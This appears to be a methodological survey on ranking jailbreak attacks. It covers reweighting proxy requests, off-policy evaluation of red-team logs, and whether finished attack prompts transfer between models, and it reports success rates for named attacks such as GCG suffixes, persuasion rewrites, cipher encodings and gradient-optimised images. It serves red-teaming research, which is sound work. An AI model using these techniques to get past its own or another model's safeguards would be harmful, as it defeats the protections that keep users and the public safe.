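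This is less impressive than it looks, because the two benchmarks gave similar scores even without reweighting. Linear regression, one of the rival methods, was used to predict each benchmark's scores from the other's. For every model, its errors in the two directions were equal in size and opposite in sign, as they would be if it predicted the same score on both benchmarks. Its average error was 1.7 points, so the weights probably improved on no correction by less than a point. When Shi, Jiang and colleagues replaced their neural networks with a common statistical model, a mixture of 80 bell curves, the average error rose to 29 points. The density of text embeddings is difficult to estimate, and a bad estimate can lead to much larger errors than making no correction.

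### Features that miss what drives refusal

Reweighting corrects only for differences in the features used to set the weights. Suppose there is no filter, but half of the technical proxies state their harmful aim openly and half hide it. B succeeds on 10 percent of those that state it and 90 percent of those that hide it, which averages to the 50 percent in the example, while A succeeds on 20 percent of both. If all the technical target requests state their aim openly, B's true success rate on the target is again 16 percent, but weights based only on whether a request is technical would again put it at 48 percent.

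Reweighting can remove this bias because the proxies include open technical requests. These requests make up 10 percent of the proxies and 80 percent of the target, so they get a weight of 8, and hidden technical requests get a weight of 0. B's estimate falls to the correct 16 percent. The effective sample size also falls, from 31 to about 16, because half of the technical proxies no longer count.

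Topic labels are likely to miss differences in wording. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used a language model to rewrite harmful requests in 25 ways and estimated how likely each version was to draw a harmful response. Rewriting sometimes changed the probability by several orders of magnitude. Weights based on topic would treat a request and its rewrites as interchangeable. The experiment did not compare attacks, so it doesn't show how often wording would change their ranking. But an attack that leaves the request legible would presumably keep much of this sensitivity to wording.

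Adding every available feature is not a good solution either, because a feature that differs between the two sets but has no effect on the outcome makes the weights more variable without removing any bias (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026, *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*). For instance, if the proxies come from a public benchmark of one-sentence requests and the target requests are all long, a classifier could separate the sets by length alone. The evaluator would then find almost no overlap, even if length made no difference to any attack.

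Jiao and colleagues therefore first learn which features predict the outcome in the labelled data, then estimate weights from only those features. Across six datasets, this method had the highest average accuracy of the four variants they compared. They also show that bias returns if the learned features lose information about the outcome. This is a serious risk for jailbreaks, because an evaluator would have to learn the features from proxy results. If none of the proxies triggers the biology filter, the evaluator will see no sign that biology affects success.

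### Reducing the influence of large weights

Even exact weights can give unstable estimates, because a few proxies may dominate the result. Several common adjustments reduce this instability, but most also introduce some bias.

Self-normalisation divides the weighted total by the sum of the weights instead of by n. Suppose 25 of the 100 proxies are technical instead of the expected 20. The weights then add up to 118.75, and the unadjusted formula would give a success rate of 119 percent for an attack that always succeeds. Dividing by 118.75 gives 100 percent. Self-normalisation adds a small bias that shrinks as the sample grows, but in the example it reduces the standard error of B's rate from about 12 points to 9. If every attack is tested on the same proxies, it cannot change the attacks' ranking, because it divides all their scores by the same number.

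Clipping sets a maximum weight. *CORA* (2026), a paper on AI agents that operate phones, weights each test by how common its app is in deployment and clips the result at both ends. Partial weights instead raise each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1, where 0 means no correction and 1 means full correction. A third option, relative weights, replaces w with w/(1 − λ + λw), which can never exceed 1/λ. All three pull the estimate back towards the proxy mix. The table shows the effect in the plain-and-technical example, after self-normalisation:

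| Weights | Plain | Technical | Attack A | Attack B | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 52% | 42% | 100 |
| Partial, λ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 40% | 45% | 64 |
| Clipped at 2 | 0.25 | 2 | 33% | 47% | 42 |
| Full | 0.25 | 4 | 28% | 48% | 31 |

Relative weights with λ = 0.5 give the same success rates as partial weights here. B is first in all the adjusted rows, but with a much smaller lead. With λ below about 0.35, A would be first again, so an evaluator who chose a low λ to get a stable estimate could undo the correction to the ranking.

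The best correction strength, λ, depends on things the evaluator does not know, such as the size of the shift and the accuracy of the weights. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) therefore averages predictions over several values of λ instead of choosing one. This method is designed for accurate prediction rather than for putting two attacks in the right order, so an evaluator ranking attacks would do better to report the order at several values of λ. If the order changes with λ, it depends on a few heavily weighted proxies or on how much of the shift the evaluator corrects.

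### When weighting is unnecessary

If one attack does better than another on every kind of request, it ranks higher under any mix of requests, so the comparison needs no weights. Weights may also be unnecessary when the evaluator fits a model that predicts each attack's success from a request's features, then averages its predictions over the target requests. In *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) show that if the model is flexible enough to describe the true relationship, the unweighted fit approaches it as the data grow, whatever the training mix. Otherwise, the fit approaches the best approximation for the training mix, and the evaluator needs weights to get the best approximation for the target mix. They prove this for kernel ridge regression, a flexible curve-fitting method, extending Shimodaira's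 result for simpler models.

Both cases can arise in the plain-and-technical example. A model with a separate success rate for each attack on each kind of request can represent the true rates exactly. Fitting it to the proxies without weights gives the four rates in the first table. Averaging these over the target mix gives success rates of 28 and 48 percent for the two attacks.

The Rasch model can't represent the true rankings here, because it gives each attack a single strength and so must rank the same attack first on both kinds of request. Fitted to the unweighted proxies, it ranks A first, since A has more successes in total, and wrongly predicts that A will win on the target requests. Fitted with the importance weights, it ranks B first, which is correct for the target requests but wrong for plain requests, where A is better.

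*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) applies the modelling approach to chatbots. It estimates each chatbot's strength on each prompt, and can then combine these estimates into a leaderboard for any chosen mix of prompts, such as one user's chat history. An equivalent for jailbreaks would estimate each attack's strength on each request. It would still need overlap, because a model fitted only to plain requests has no data to support its predictions about technical ones. Lam and colleagues combine the two approaches by using weights to correct a fitted model's errors, which is related to the doubly robust estimates used with logged data.

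### An interval for the difference between two attacks

Weighting reduces the effective sample size, so error bars matter even more for a weighted ranking than for an ordinary one. The relevant interval is for the difference between two attacks. Separate intervals for each attack can overlap even when the difference is clear, and they lose the benefit of pairing results by request.

In the example, B leads by 20 points after weighting. If the two attacks' results are independent within each kind of request, the standard error of that lead is about 12 points, and the 95 percent interval runs from about −3 to 43. So 100 proxies are not enough to show that B is better on the target, even though the weights are exact and the true lead is large. Each technical proxy on which only B succeeds adds 4 points to its lead, while a plain one adds a quarter of a point, so the ranking depends on a handful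 of technical results.

Partial weights would not help. With λ = 0.5 the standard error falls to about 8 points, but B's lead falls to 5.

Choosing a better mix of proxies before testing would help much more. If the evaluator had used 20 plain and 80 technical proxies, the standard error would have been about 6.5 points and the interval about 7 to 33. Reweighting is therefore most useful when results already exist or technical proxies are scarce.

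Resampling is a practical way to calculate the interval. The evaluator repeatedly draws requests at random with replacement, keeping all the attacks' results on each request together, and recalculates the weighted difference each time. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) resampled whole prompts to calculate intervals for results pooled over six models, which had all answered the same 600 prompts. If the weights come from a classifier, the evaluator should also resample the target requests and retrain the classifier each time, because otherwise the interval leaves out the uncertainty in the weights.

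The judge's error rates may need weights too. Shi, Liu and Zhou study a case with a small sample of reliable labels, a larger sample of less reliable labels and a target with no labels. They point out that each labelled sample can differ from the target in a different way and so needs its own correction. In a jailbreak test, the hand-labelled responses used to find the judge's mistakes may come from a different mix of requests than the proxies do. Applying the proxies' weights to those responses would then correct for the wrong shift. Shi, Liu and Zhou's intervals account for uncertainty from all three samples. They tested the method on changes over time in the mix of prompts on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers.

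None of these intervals accounts for the error that arises if the two conditions fail. In the filter example, adding proxies would only narrow the interval around an estimate that wrongly puts B ahead.

### Whether anyone has reweighted a jailbreak ranking

No published study appears to have used importance weights to estimate a jailbreak ranking on target requests from results on proxy prompts. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends that benchmark builders publish scores reweighted to match the prompts a model receives in deployment, but it covers general benchmarks rather than attacks.

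The closest experiment is in *Prompt Risk Control* by Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024). They had 40,000 ordinary chatbot queries, with toxicity scores for the model's responses, and about 39,000 red-teaming queries, which they treated as unscored. They trained a classifier on text embeddings to tell the two sets apart and used it to estimate a weight for each ordinary query. They then kept each ordinary query with a probability proportional to its weight, which leaves a smaller sample that resembles the red-teaming queries. In the plain-and-technical example, this procedure would keep all 20 technical proxies and about 5 of the 80 plain ones.

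From that sample, Zollo and colleagues calculated an upper limit on the median toxicity of the responses to red-team queries. The limit, 0.01541, was valid but nearly 19 times the true median of 0.00083. A limit calculated without weights was 0.00078, slightly below the true median. They wanted a guarantee that a single system prompt was safe enough, and a loose limit can provide that. Such a loose limit would be of little use for ranking attacks, because two quite different attacks could have almost the same limit.

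Testing the method on a jailbreak ranking would not require new attacks, because Shukla and colleagues already have results for 70 attacks on about 9,000 requests, with each request labelled simple or complex. Someone could draw a sample of mostly simple requests, reweight it to match a mostly complex set, and compare the predicted ranking with the actual ranking on that set. Success would show that weights can correct for technical wording, but not that they work on a commercial system with filters for particular domains.

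## Estimating attack performance from logged red-team attempts

Reweighting proxy results is simplest when the evaluator has tried every attack on the same requests, but red-team logs seldom contain such data. Testers usually pick an attack they expect to work on a given request, and they give up on attacks that keep failing. An attack's raw success rate in a log therefore depends on both how effective it is and which requests testers tried it on.

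*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares raw success rates in logs from Crucible, a set of AI hacking challenges. Users succeeded 69.5 percent of the time when they automated at least part of their work on a challenge and 47.6 percent when they worked only by hand. But only 3 to 5 percent of users automated anything, and they chose to do so themselves. The gap appeared in most types of challenge, so it probably doesn't come from people automating only the easy ones. It could still come from skill, because people who can write an attack script may also be better at breaking models by hand.

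Off-policy evaluation tries to correct for such choices. It uses data collected under one way of choosing actions to estimate how well another way would have performed.

### An example with easy and hard requests

*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) treats this kind of data as a contextual bandit. For instance, a website that shows a visitor one advert learns whether the visitor clicked on it, but not whether they would have clicked on another. In a red-team log, the request is the context, the attack is the action and the judge's verdict is the reward, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The log has a verdict only for the attack the tester chose. An attack's propensity is the probability that the tester would choose it for a given request.

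Suppose a red team had 100 easy requests and 100 hard ones, and used one of two attacks on each:

| | Easy requests | Hard requests | Raw success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 72 of 90 (80%) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 73% |
| Attack B | 9 of 10 (90%) | 18 of 90 (20%) | 27% |

B is better on both kinds of request, but A's raw success rate is 46 points higher because testers mostly used A on easy requests. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. If testers tried both attacks on all 200 requests, A would succeed on 45 percent and B on 55 percent.

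Weighting each success by the inverse of the attack's propensity recovers these figures. A's propensity was 0.9 on easy requests and 0.1 on hard ones, and B's were the reverse. One of A's results on a hard request therefore stands for ten hard requests:

A: (72/0.9 + 1/0.1)/200 = 45%
B: (9/0.1 + 18/0.9)/200 = 55%

The attacks the testers chose succeeded on 100 of the 200 requests, so using B every time would have raised their success rate by 5 percentage points.

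The corrected estimates are much less certain than the raw rates appear to be. B's 10-point lead has a standard error of about 7 points, so its 95 percent interval runs from about −4 to 24. If A had succeeded on three of its ten hard requests instead of one, the two attacks would be tied. A's raw lead of 46 points is about seven times its standard error, but it is in the wrong direction.

### Three estimators

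Let p(a, x) be the probability that attack a succeeds on request x, and let g(a | x) be the attack's propensity. The log has n entries, each with a request xᵢ, the attack aᵢ that the tester chose, and the verdict yᵢ. The aim is to estimate V(a), the success rate attack a would have had if it had been used on all n requests.

An outcome model predicts the missing verdicts. The evaluator fits a model p̂(a, x) to the results in the log, then averages its predictions for attack a over every request, including those on which testers used something else:

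estimated V(a) = (1/n) Σᵢ p̂(a, xᵢ)

This is correct if the model's predictions are correct. In the example, a model with a separate success rate for each attack on each kind of request gives 45 percent for A and 55 percent for B. A model that ignores difficulty predicts 73 percent for A and 27 percent for B on every request, which are the raw rates. Outcome models also tend to be least reliable on requests for which testers avoided the attack, because they have the least data there, and these are the requests where their predictions matter most.

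Inverse propensity weighting does not need a model of success:

estimated V(a) = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = a] · yᵢ / g(a | xᵢ)

Here 1[aᵢ = a] is 1 if the tester used attack a and 0 otherwise. The method works because testers use the attack on request x with probability g, and when they do, the request contributes p/g on average. Its expected contribution is therefore g · p/g = p. The method needs correct propensities. An evaluator who wrongly assumed that testers chose between A and B by tossing a coin would use a propensity of 0.5 for every request and get 73 and 27 percent again.

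The doubly robust estimator starts with the outcome model's predictions and uses the weighted results to correct them:

estimated V(a) = (1/n) Σᵢ { p̂(a, xᵢ) + 1[aᵢ = a] · (yᵢ − p̂(a, xᵢ)) / ĝ(a | xᵢ) }

where ĝ is the evaluator's estimate of the propensity. On average, a request contributes p̂ + (g/ĝ)(p − p̂). Subtracting the true value p leaves the error:

error = (p̂ − p) · (1 − g/ĝ)

The error is zero if either the outcome model or the propensities are correct. If both are slightly wrong, the error is the product of two small numbers. For instance, if the outcome model's predictions are 10 points too high and g/ĝ is 0.8, the estimate is only 2 points too high.

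If the outcome model in the example wrongly predicts that A succeeds on 73 percent of every kind of request, but the propensities are right, the correction term is −28 points and the estimate is the true 45 percent. But if the log doesn't record difficulty, the evaluator will get both the model and the propensities wrong, and the doubly robust estimate for A will be 73 percent. An unrecorded feature that affects both the tester's choice of attack and the attack's success biases all three estimators.

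Dudík and colleagues compared the estimators on nine public classification datasets for which they knew every right answer. For each test item, they revealed the result of only one randomly chosen label, as if it were a logged action. The outcome model was badly biased. The weighting and doubly robust estimators were unbiased, and the doubly robust one had the smaller error. The test favoured weighting because every propensity was known exactly. Someone could repeat the comparison with a complete table of jailbreak results, such as the one from Shukla and colleagues, and hide results in a way that imitates testers' habits.

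### When the mix of requests also changes

The requests in the log may also differ in mix from the target requests. Kato, Uehara and Yasui (2020), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for External Validity under a Covariate Shift*, handle this by multiplying two weights. One is the inverse propensity, which corrects for the choice of attack. The other is the importance weight r(x), which corrects for the mix of requests:

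estimated V(a) = (1/n) Σᵢ r(xᵢ) · 1[aᵢ = a] · yᵢ / g(a | xᵢ)

If 20 percent of the target requests are easy and 80 percent are hard, r is 0.4 for easy requests and 1.6 for hard ones. The estimates become

A: (0.4 × 72/0.9 + 1.6 × 1/0.1)/200 = 24%
B: (0.4 × 9/0.1 + 1.6 × 18/0.9)/200 = 34%

These match the true rates for that mix. But each of A's hard results now has a weight of 16, so one more success would raise A's estimate by 8 points. The effective sample size of A's 100 attempts falls from 36 to about 16.

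Kato and colleagues also give a doubly robust version, which averages the outcome model's predictions over the target requests and then uses the weighted log to correct that average. The estimate is accurate in large samples if either the outcome model or the product of the two weights is correct. A red team that assigns attacks at random knows the propensities but still has to estimate r(x).

### What human testers leave out of the log

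Human testers rarely know their propensities, meaning how likely they were to choose each attack. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) released 38,961 attacks by 324 crowdworkers on Anthropic's models. They assigned the workers to models at random, so it is reasonable to compare the models. But the workers chose their own topics and methods, and about 50 of them made roughly 80 percent of the attacks. If a few skilled workers preferred one method, that method would look strong because of their skill.

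An evaluator can try to reconstruct the propensities by training a classifier to predict which attack a tester chose from the request, the tester's identity and the date. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) did something similar for a chatbot that chose tools and conversational styles, and capped the weights at 50. Reconstruction is more plausible when software makes the choice, because a log can record all of its inputs. A human tester may pick an attack because the wording of a request suggests it will work, without recording that reason. If testers are any good at judging this, the weighted estimate will still overstate how well the attack works.

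Including the tester's identity helps only if individual testers used more than one attack, because a tester who always used the same attack provides no comparison between attacks.

Randomising some of the attack choices is a better solution. For example, a team with ten attacks could pick the attack at random for a fifth of its requests. Each attack then has a propensity of 0.1 on those requests, so the team can use them to estimate success rates without guessing why red-teamers chose particular attacks.

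The log must also include failures. Kimura and Hino give a theorem showing that weighting can correct for selective data if, among cases with the same features, selection does not depend on the outcome. Testers who save successes and discard failures violate this condition. If they logged all of B's results but only a quarter of A's failures, A's 10 percent success rate on hard requests would look like 31 percent, higher than B's 20 percent, and no propensity would correct the error.

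### Attacks that testers never tried on some requests

If testers never use an attack on some kind of request, its propensity there is zero and the log contains no evidence about how well it works on those requests. Suppose the red team in the example had used A on 90 easy requests and no hard ones. The inverse-propensity formula would give (72/0.9)/200 = 40 percent, because it would in effect count every hard request as a failure. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by 200 would give 80 percent, which assumes that A succeeds as often on hard requests as on easy ones. An outcome model would have to extrapolate A's success rate on hard requests from other data.

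Without further assumptions, A's success rate could be anywhere from 40 percent, if A fails on every hard request, to 90 percent, if it succeeds on all of them. B's 55 percent falls inside that range, so the evaluator cannot rank the two attacks from this log.

This problem is probably common in red-team logs, because experienced testers avoid combinations they think are hopeless. If they are right, counting the untried combinations as failures is reasonable, but the ranking then depends on the testers' opinion rather than on results.

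### Logs in which early results affect later choices

Many red teams, human or automated, use early results to decide what to try next. This biases raw success rates even if all the requests are equally difficult. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example. A tester tries two attacks once each, then spends a third attempt on whichever did better, or on the first if they tied. If both attacks truly succeed half the time, the measured rate for each will average about 44 percent.

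The rates are too low because an attack that fails at first through bad luck may never be tried again, while one that succeeds at first through good luck is retried, which tends to bring its average back down. Nie and colleagues prove that this downward bias affects many common methods for choosing what to test next.

The bias can also change the order of attacks with similar true rates. If the true rates are 90 percent for the first attack and 89 percent for the second, their formulas give average measured rates of 86.0 and 88.5 percent.

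Stopping at a success has the opposite effect. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, show that if a tester repeats an attack until it first works, its measured success rate per try averages

μ · log(1/μ) / (1 − μ)

where μ is the true rate and log is the natural logarithm. An attack that works on 10 percent of tries would average 26 percent. This happens when the evaluator calculates a rate for each request and then averages the rates. Dividing total successes by total tries over many requests removes the bias, provided that the true rate is the same on every request.

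Real requests vary in difficulty, and attackers make more attempts on the harder ones. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), paid testers repeatedly revised their attacks on GPT-5-Mini, averaging about 33 attempts per task. They succeeded on 36.2 percent of tasks but only 1.5 percent of attempts. Against a more robust version of the model, they made more attempts per task and succeeded on only 11.7 percent of tasks. A success rate per attempt, unlike ASR, therefore gives extra weight to the cases where attacks fail.

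Inverse propensity weighting can remove the bias from adaptive choices if the evaluator knows the propensity at each step, given everything before it, but the estimates may still be very erratic. Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, consider a trial that picks evenly between two options in its first half, then picks the leader 90 percent of the time. In such a trial, an attack that falls behind by chance gets few further attempts, each with a weight of 10, while one that gets ahead gets many attempts with small weights. The estimate is right on average, but it is precise in some runs and very noisy in others, so the usual formulas for confidence intervals are unreliable.

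Hadad and colleagues solve this with a version of the doubly robust estimator that gives less weight to periods when the attack's propensity was low. Its confidence intervals are valid in large samples if the propensities are known and testers keep trying the attack, so the method does not work for an attack that a red team abandoned after a few failures.

### Attempts that run over several turns

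In a conversation, the tester may choose a new move after every reply. To evaluate a different way of choosing moves, the evaluator must multiply the weights for all the turns. Suppose testers picked at random among three moves at each turn, and the evaluator wants to know how one fixed sequence of moves would have done. With four turns, only one conversation in 81 follows the sequence, and it gets a weight of 81. With eight turns, only about one or two in 10,000 would be usable.

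*Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the squared error of such estimates can double with each additional step. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) avoids multiplying weights across steps by weighting how often each situation and action occurs, instead of weighting whole sequences. This method is harder to apply to conversations because two conversations almost never reach exactly the same point. The health-coaching study evaluated each turn separately and made no claim about the value of a whole conversation.

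If testers commit to a strategy before they start, the evaluator can treat the whole conversation as one action with one propensity. The resulting estimate applies to the strategy as those testers carried it out, including their improvisations. It may not hold for a different team or an automated version.

### A target model that changes during logging

Developers often update a model or its filters while red-teaming continues, so an attack's chance of success can change over time. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) assumes that the chance of each outcome, given the context and the action, stays the same. *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (Li and Zhao, 2026) drops that assumption and shows that inverse propensity weighting still gives an unbiased estimate of the average over the period of the experiment.

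However, an evaluator usually wants to know how well attacks work on the current version. Suppose B succeeded on 60 percent of requests before an update and 10 percent after it, while A succeeded on 30 percent throughout. If half of the requests came before the update, the weighted estimates would be 35 percent for B and 30 percent for A. An evaluator who chose B would have a selection regret of 20 points on the current version. Changes between versions can be large. In *GPT-Red* (2026), replayed attacks from an automated red-teamer succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models.

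The simplest precaution is to record the version with every attempt and use only the results since the last update. This leaves less data, and it doesn't work if the developer changes a filter without announcing it.

### Choosing the best of many estimates

The top-ranked attack in a log tends to look better than it is, as in any noisy ranking. Logs make this worse because some attacks have far noisier estimates than others. Rarely tried attacks have the largest weights, so they are the most likely to get a very high estimate by luck.

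Suppose a log contains one well-tested attack with a true success rate of 50 percent and a standard error of 3 points, and ten rarely tried attacks with true rates of 40 percent and standard errors of 15 points. More than 90 percent of the time, one of the ten will have the highest estimate, and choosing it would mean a regret of 10 points.

Ranking the attacks by the lower end of their 95 percent intervals would reduce the chance of this mistake to about one in eight, but it can place a strong attack too low if testers seldom used it. A red team can instead use the log to draw up a shortlist that includes any promising attack with a wide interval, then test the shortlist on new requests.

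### Uses in language-model safety

No published study appears to have used off-policy evaluation to rank jailbreaks from logged attempts. A few recent papers apply it to language models for other purposes, and their results suggest where it could work for red-team logs.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) tested 13 estimators on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts and five configurations of a language-model system. Each action was a whole response, and the evaluator had to estimate one configuration's performance from responses written by another. Inverse propensity weighting, even with stabilised weights, ranked pairs of configurations correctly only 47 percent of the time, no better than chance. Generating new responses and scoring them with a calibrated judge ranked them correctly 94 percent of the time. Adding the logged data through a doubly robust estimator did not improve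 on this.

The effective sample size was above 80 percent of the actual one, so a few large weights did not cause the failure. Landesberg and Narayan attribute it to poor coverage, since one configuration rarely produces responses typical of another. They add that the methods may still work when there are few options, such as when choosing which of several tools to use. A red-team log is closer to this case if the action is one of a dozen attack strategies, but overlap is unlikely if the action is the exact text of an attack prompt.

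Two other papers try to avoid the problem of missing or unstable propensities, though neither ranks attacks. *OTROPE* (2026) avoids probability ratios for whole responses, which are unstable when responses are long. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) uses a learned simulator to evaluate AI agents when the data come from an unknown mixture of policies.

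The closest work in safety uses importance sampling to estimate how often a model produces rare harmful outputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* draws outputs from a second model, then weights each one by how likely it was under the model of interest relative to the second. The evaluator chooses the second model and can calculate both probabilities, so there is no need to reconstruct how human testers made their choices. Coverage is still a problem because, according to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), the weights become extremely large if the second model seldom produces some of the failures that the original model is prone to. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and shift effort towards partly written responses that seem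 likely to become harmful. All three methods collect new outputs, so they do not address the main difficulty with red-team logs, which is that testers made choices for reasons they did not record.

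## Whether a finished attack prompt works on another model

After working on a surrogate model, an evaluator can either send a finished attack prompt to the target unchanged or rerun the attack strategy on the target to produce new prompts. Papers call both "transfer", but a strategy can do well at one and badly at the other.

Benchmark builders who send the same texts to every model depend on finished prompts. So do attackers who can't risk many failures, for instance because the provider would suspend their account. A red team with unrestricted access to the target can rerun the attack strategy to write new prompts, so it needs finished prompts only as a starting point.

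### Reusing a prompt and rerunning a strategy

Some strategies put every request into the same template or cipher, so rerunning them on another model produces the same text as reusing the finished prompt. The results can differ for strategies that search, meaning that they try a prompt, look at how the model responds and revise it. Rerunning such a strategy lets it adapt to the target, while a finished prompt is adapted only to the source, the model on which the strategy built it.

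A search can also succeed through luck. Suppose a strategy tries 100 prompts for each request, and each prompt has a 2 percent chance of working on either of two models. The search will succeed on about 87 percent of requests on either model, but the prompt that worked has a 2 percent chance of working again. If the evaluator sends it once to the second model, the success rate will seem to fall from 87 to 2 percent, even though the models behave identically. The evaluator can avoid this mistake by resending each finished prompt to the source model and using that result as the baseline.

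Xu and colleagues measured both kinds of success for 13 attacks. They ran each attack afresh on ten models. Separately, they built prompts on four source models (DeepSeek-v3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B) and sent them to three others (Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B). The average success rates were:

| Attack | Rerun on ten models | Finished prompts on three other models |
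|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 66.6% | 32.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 61.4% | 30.6% |
| LLM-Adaptive | 57.7% | 43.4% |
| CodeAttack | 54.6% | 18.0% |
| GPTFuzzer | 52.2% | 7.8% |
| PAIR | 50.2% | 28.4% |
| PAP | 48.6% | 35.8% |
| Flip | 41.5% | 22.9% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 40.2% | 30.0% |
| MultiJail | 29.7% | 19.2% |
| CipherChat | 27.4% | 3.7% |
| DrAttack | 25.6% | 11.4% |
| Best-of-N | 18.1% | 4.1% |

LLM-Adaptive's prompts transferred best, but even they worked less than half the time. The two columns order 20 of the 78 pairs of attacks differently (Kendall's tau of 0.49). GPTFuzzer, which mutates a stock of templates, drops from fifth to eleventh. PAP, which rewrites the request using persuasion techniques, rises from seventh to second. An evaluator who chose the best attack in the first column and reused its finished prompts would have a selection regret of 11 points.

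Some of this disagreement probably arises because the two columns use different target models. CipherChat encodes the request without using the source model, so rerunning it on the three targets would produce much the same prompts. Its low score in the second column must therefore come from the targets, which may be worse at reading ciphers. To separate the effect of changing targets from the effect of reusing prompts, someone would have to rerun all 13 attacks on the same three targets.

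### Different ways to count a transfer

Xu and colleagues count every prompt that an attack produced, including those that failed on the source. They also report a transfer ratio, the success rate on the target divided by the success rate on the source. Ranking attacks by this ratio favors those that often fail on the source. DrAttack has the highest average ratio, 2.62, although only 11.4 percent of its prompts worked on the targets. Xu and colleagues suggest that ratios above 1 arise when the source is better protected than the target. DrAttack succeeded on only 2.5 percent of requests against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so with that model as the source, even a modest success rate on a target would give a large ratio.

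Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, count a prompt as transferring only if it works on both models. A further option is to consider only the prompts that worked on the source and ask what share of them also work on the target. An invented example with 100 prompts from each of two attacks shows that these measures can disagree:

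| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Worked on the source | 80 | 20 |
| Worked on both | 24 | 12 |
| Worked on the target only | 1 | 10 |
| Success rate on the target | 25% | 22% |
| Transfer ratio | 0.31 | 1.10 |
| Success on the target, given success on the source | 30% | 60% |

Attack A is better if the evaluator will send all 100 prompts to the target, but Attack B is better if they will send only the prompts that worked on the source.

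Cai and colleagues built attack prompts on three large models and sent them to six small ones, collecting up to 35 responses to each prompt. They report that collecting more responses barely raised the transfer rate. But their rate is an average over responses, not the chance of at least one success, so there is little reason to expect it to rise. Their result does not rule out that an attacker could gain by repeating a prompt.

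### Early reports of transfer and failures to find it

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which introduced GCG, made the transfer of finished prompts between models a central concern. GCG adds a suffix of mostly meaningless text to a request. According to Cai and colleagues, suffixes built on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco succeeded more than 45 percent of the time on GPT-4 and Claude 1, and more than 85 percent on GPT-3.5. This suggested that anyone with an open model could attack a closed one without first testing prompts on it.

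Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested adversarial trigger strings on 13 open models and found that they transferred inconsistently and that some models were much more robust than others. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, note that transfer is especially unreliable against models trained heavily for safety or trained on people's preferences between answers.

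These findings don't contradict the 2023 results, because a suffix can work on several well-known models and still fail on many others. Researchers add to the confusion by using "universal" both for an attack that works on many requests and for one that works on many models.

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, found much less transfer when the attack was an image. They tested more than 40 models that accept both images and text, using gradients to adjust an image until it made a model comply with harmful requests. The image always worked on the model they had attacked, and it also worked on requests they had not used to build it. It had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same image-processing component or underlying language model. An image built against eight models at once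 worked on all eight but on none outside the group.

Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for transfer between nearly identical models. On three targets that differed from the attacked model only in having additional training data, the image raised harmfulness scores from about 15 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, compared with about 87.5 percent on the attacked model. The effect faded when they trained the attacked model for longer. After three passes through the data instead of one, the score was about 40 percent, close to the 30 percent it would have had without the attack.

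The researchers obtained strong transfer only by attacking eight models that were all very similar to the target. Even these attacks failed to transfer when the target was trained in two stages instead of one. The researchers stress that their results do not prove that transferable image attacks are impossible.

Since then, researchers have mostly studied under what conditions finished prompts transfer, rather than whether they do. The figures in Xu and colleagues' table range from 4 to 43 percent, so a single yes-or-no answer was unlikely to be right.

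### Strength on one model and similarity to another

Angell and colleagues looked for measurable properties that predict transfer. They tested 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 attack prompts. They then collected ten responses to each prompt from every model, about two million in all. A language model scored each response from 0 to 1 using Souly and colleagues' rubric.

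They calculated two scores for each prompt on each model. If J₁ to J₁₀ are the judge's scores for the ten responses, then

strength = (J₁ + … + J₁₀)/10

success = max(J₁, …, J₁₀)

Strength measures how reliably a prompt works, and success measures the most harmful response an attacker could get in ten tries. A prompt with one fully harmful response and nine refusals has a strength of 0.1 and a success score of 1. Nearly one prompt in five received both the lowest and highest possible scores across its ten responses. A researcher who collected only one response from each model could therefore conclude that such a prompt had failed to transfer when another try might have worked.

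Angell and colleagues used 10,000 harmless instructions to measure how similar two models are. As a model processes an instruction, it converts the text into a list of numbers called a representation. For each instruction, they found the 100 others with the closest representations in each model. The similarity score is the number of neighbour links found in both models, divided by the number found in either. If 50 of an instruction's 100 neighbours are the same in both models, its score is 50/150, or 0.33. Because the instructions are harmless, the score should not depend directly on how the models refuse.

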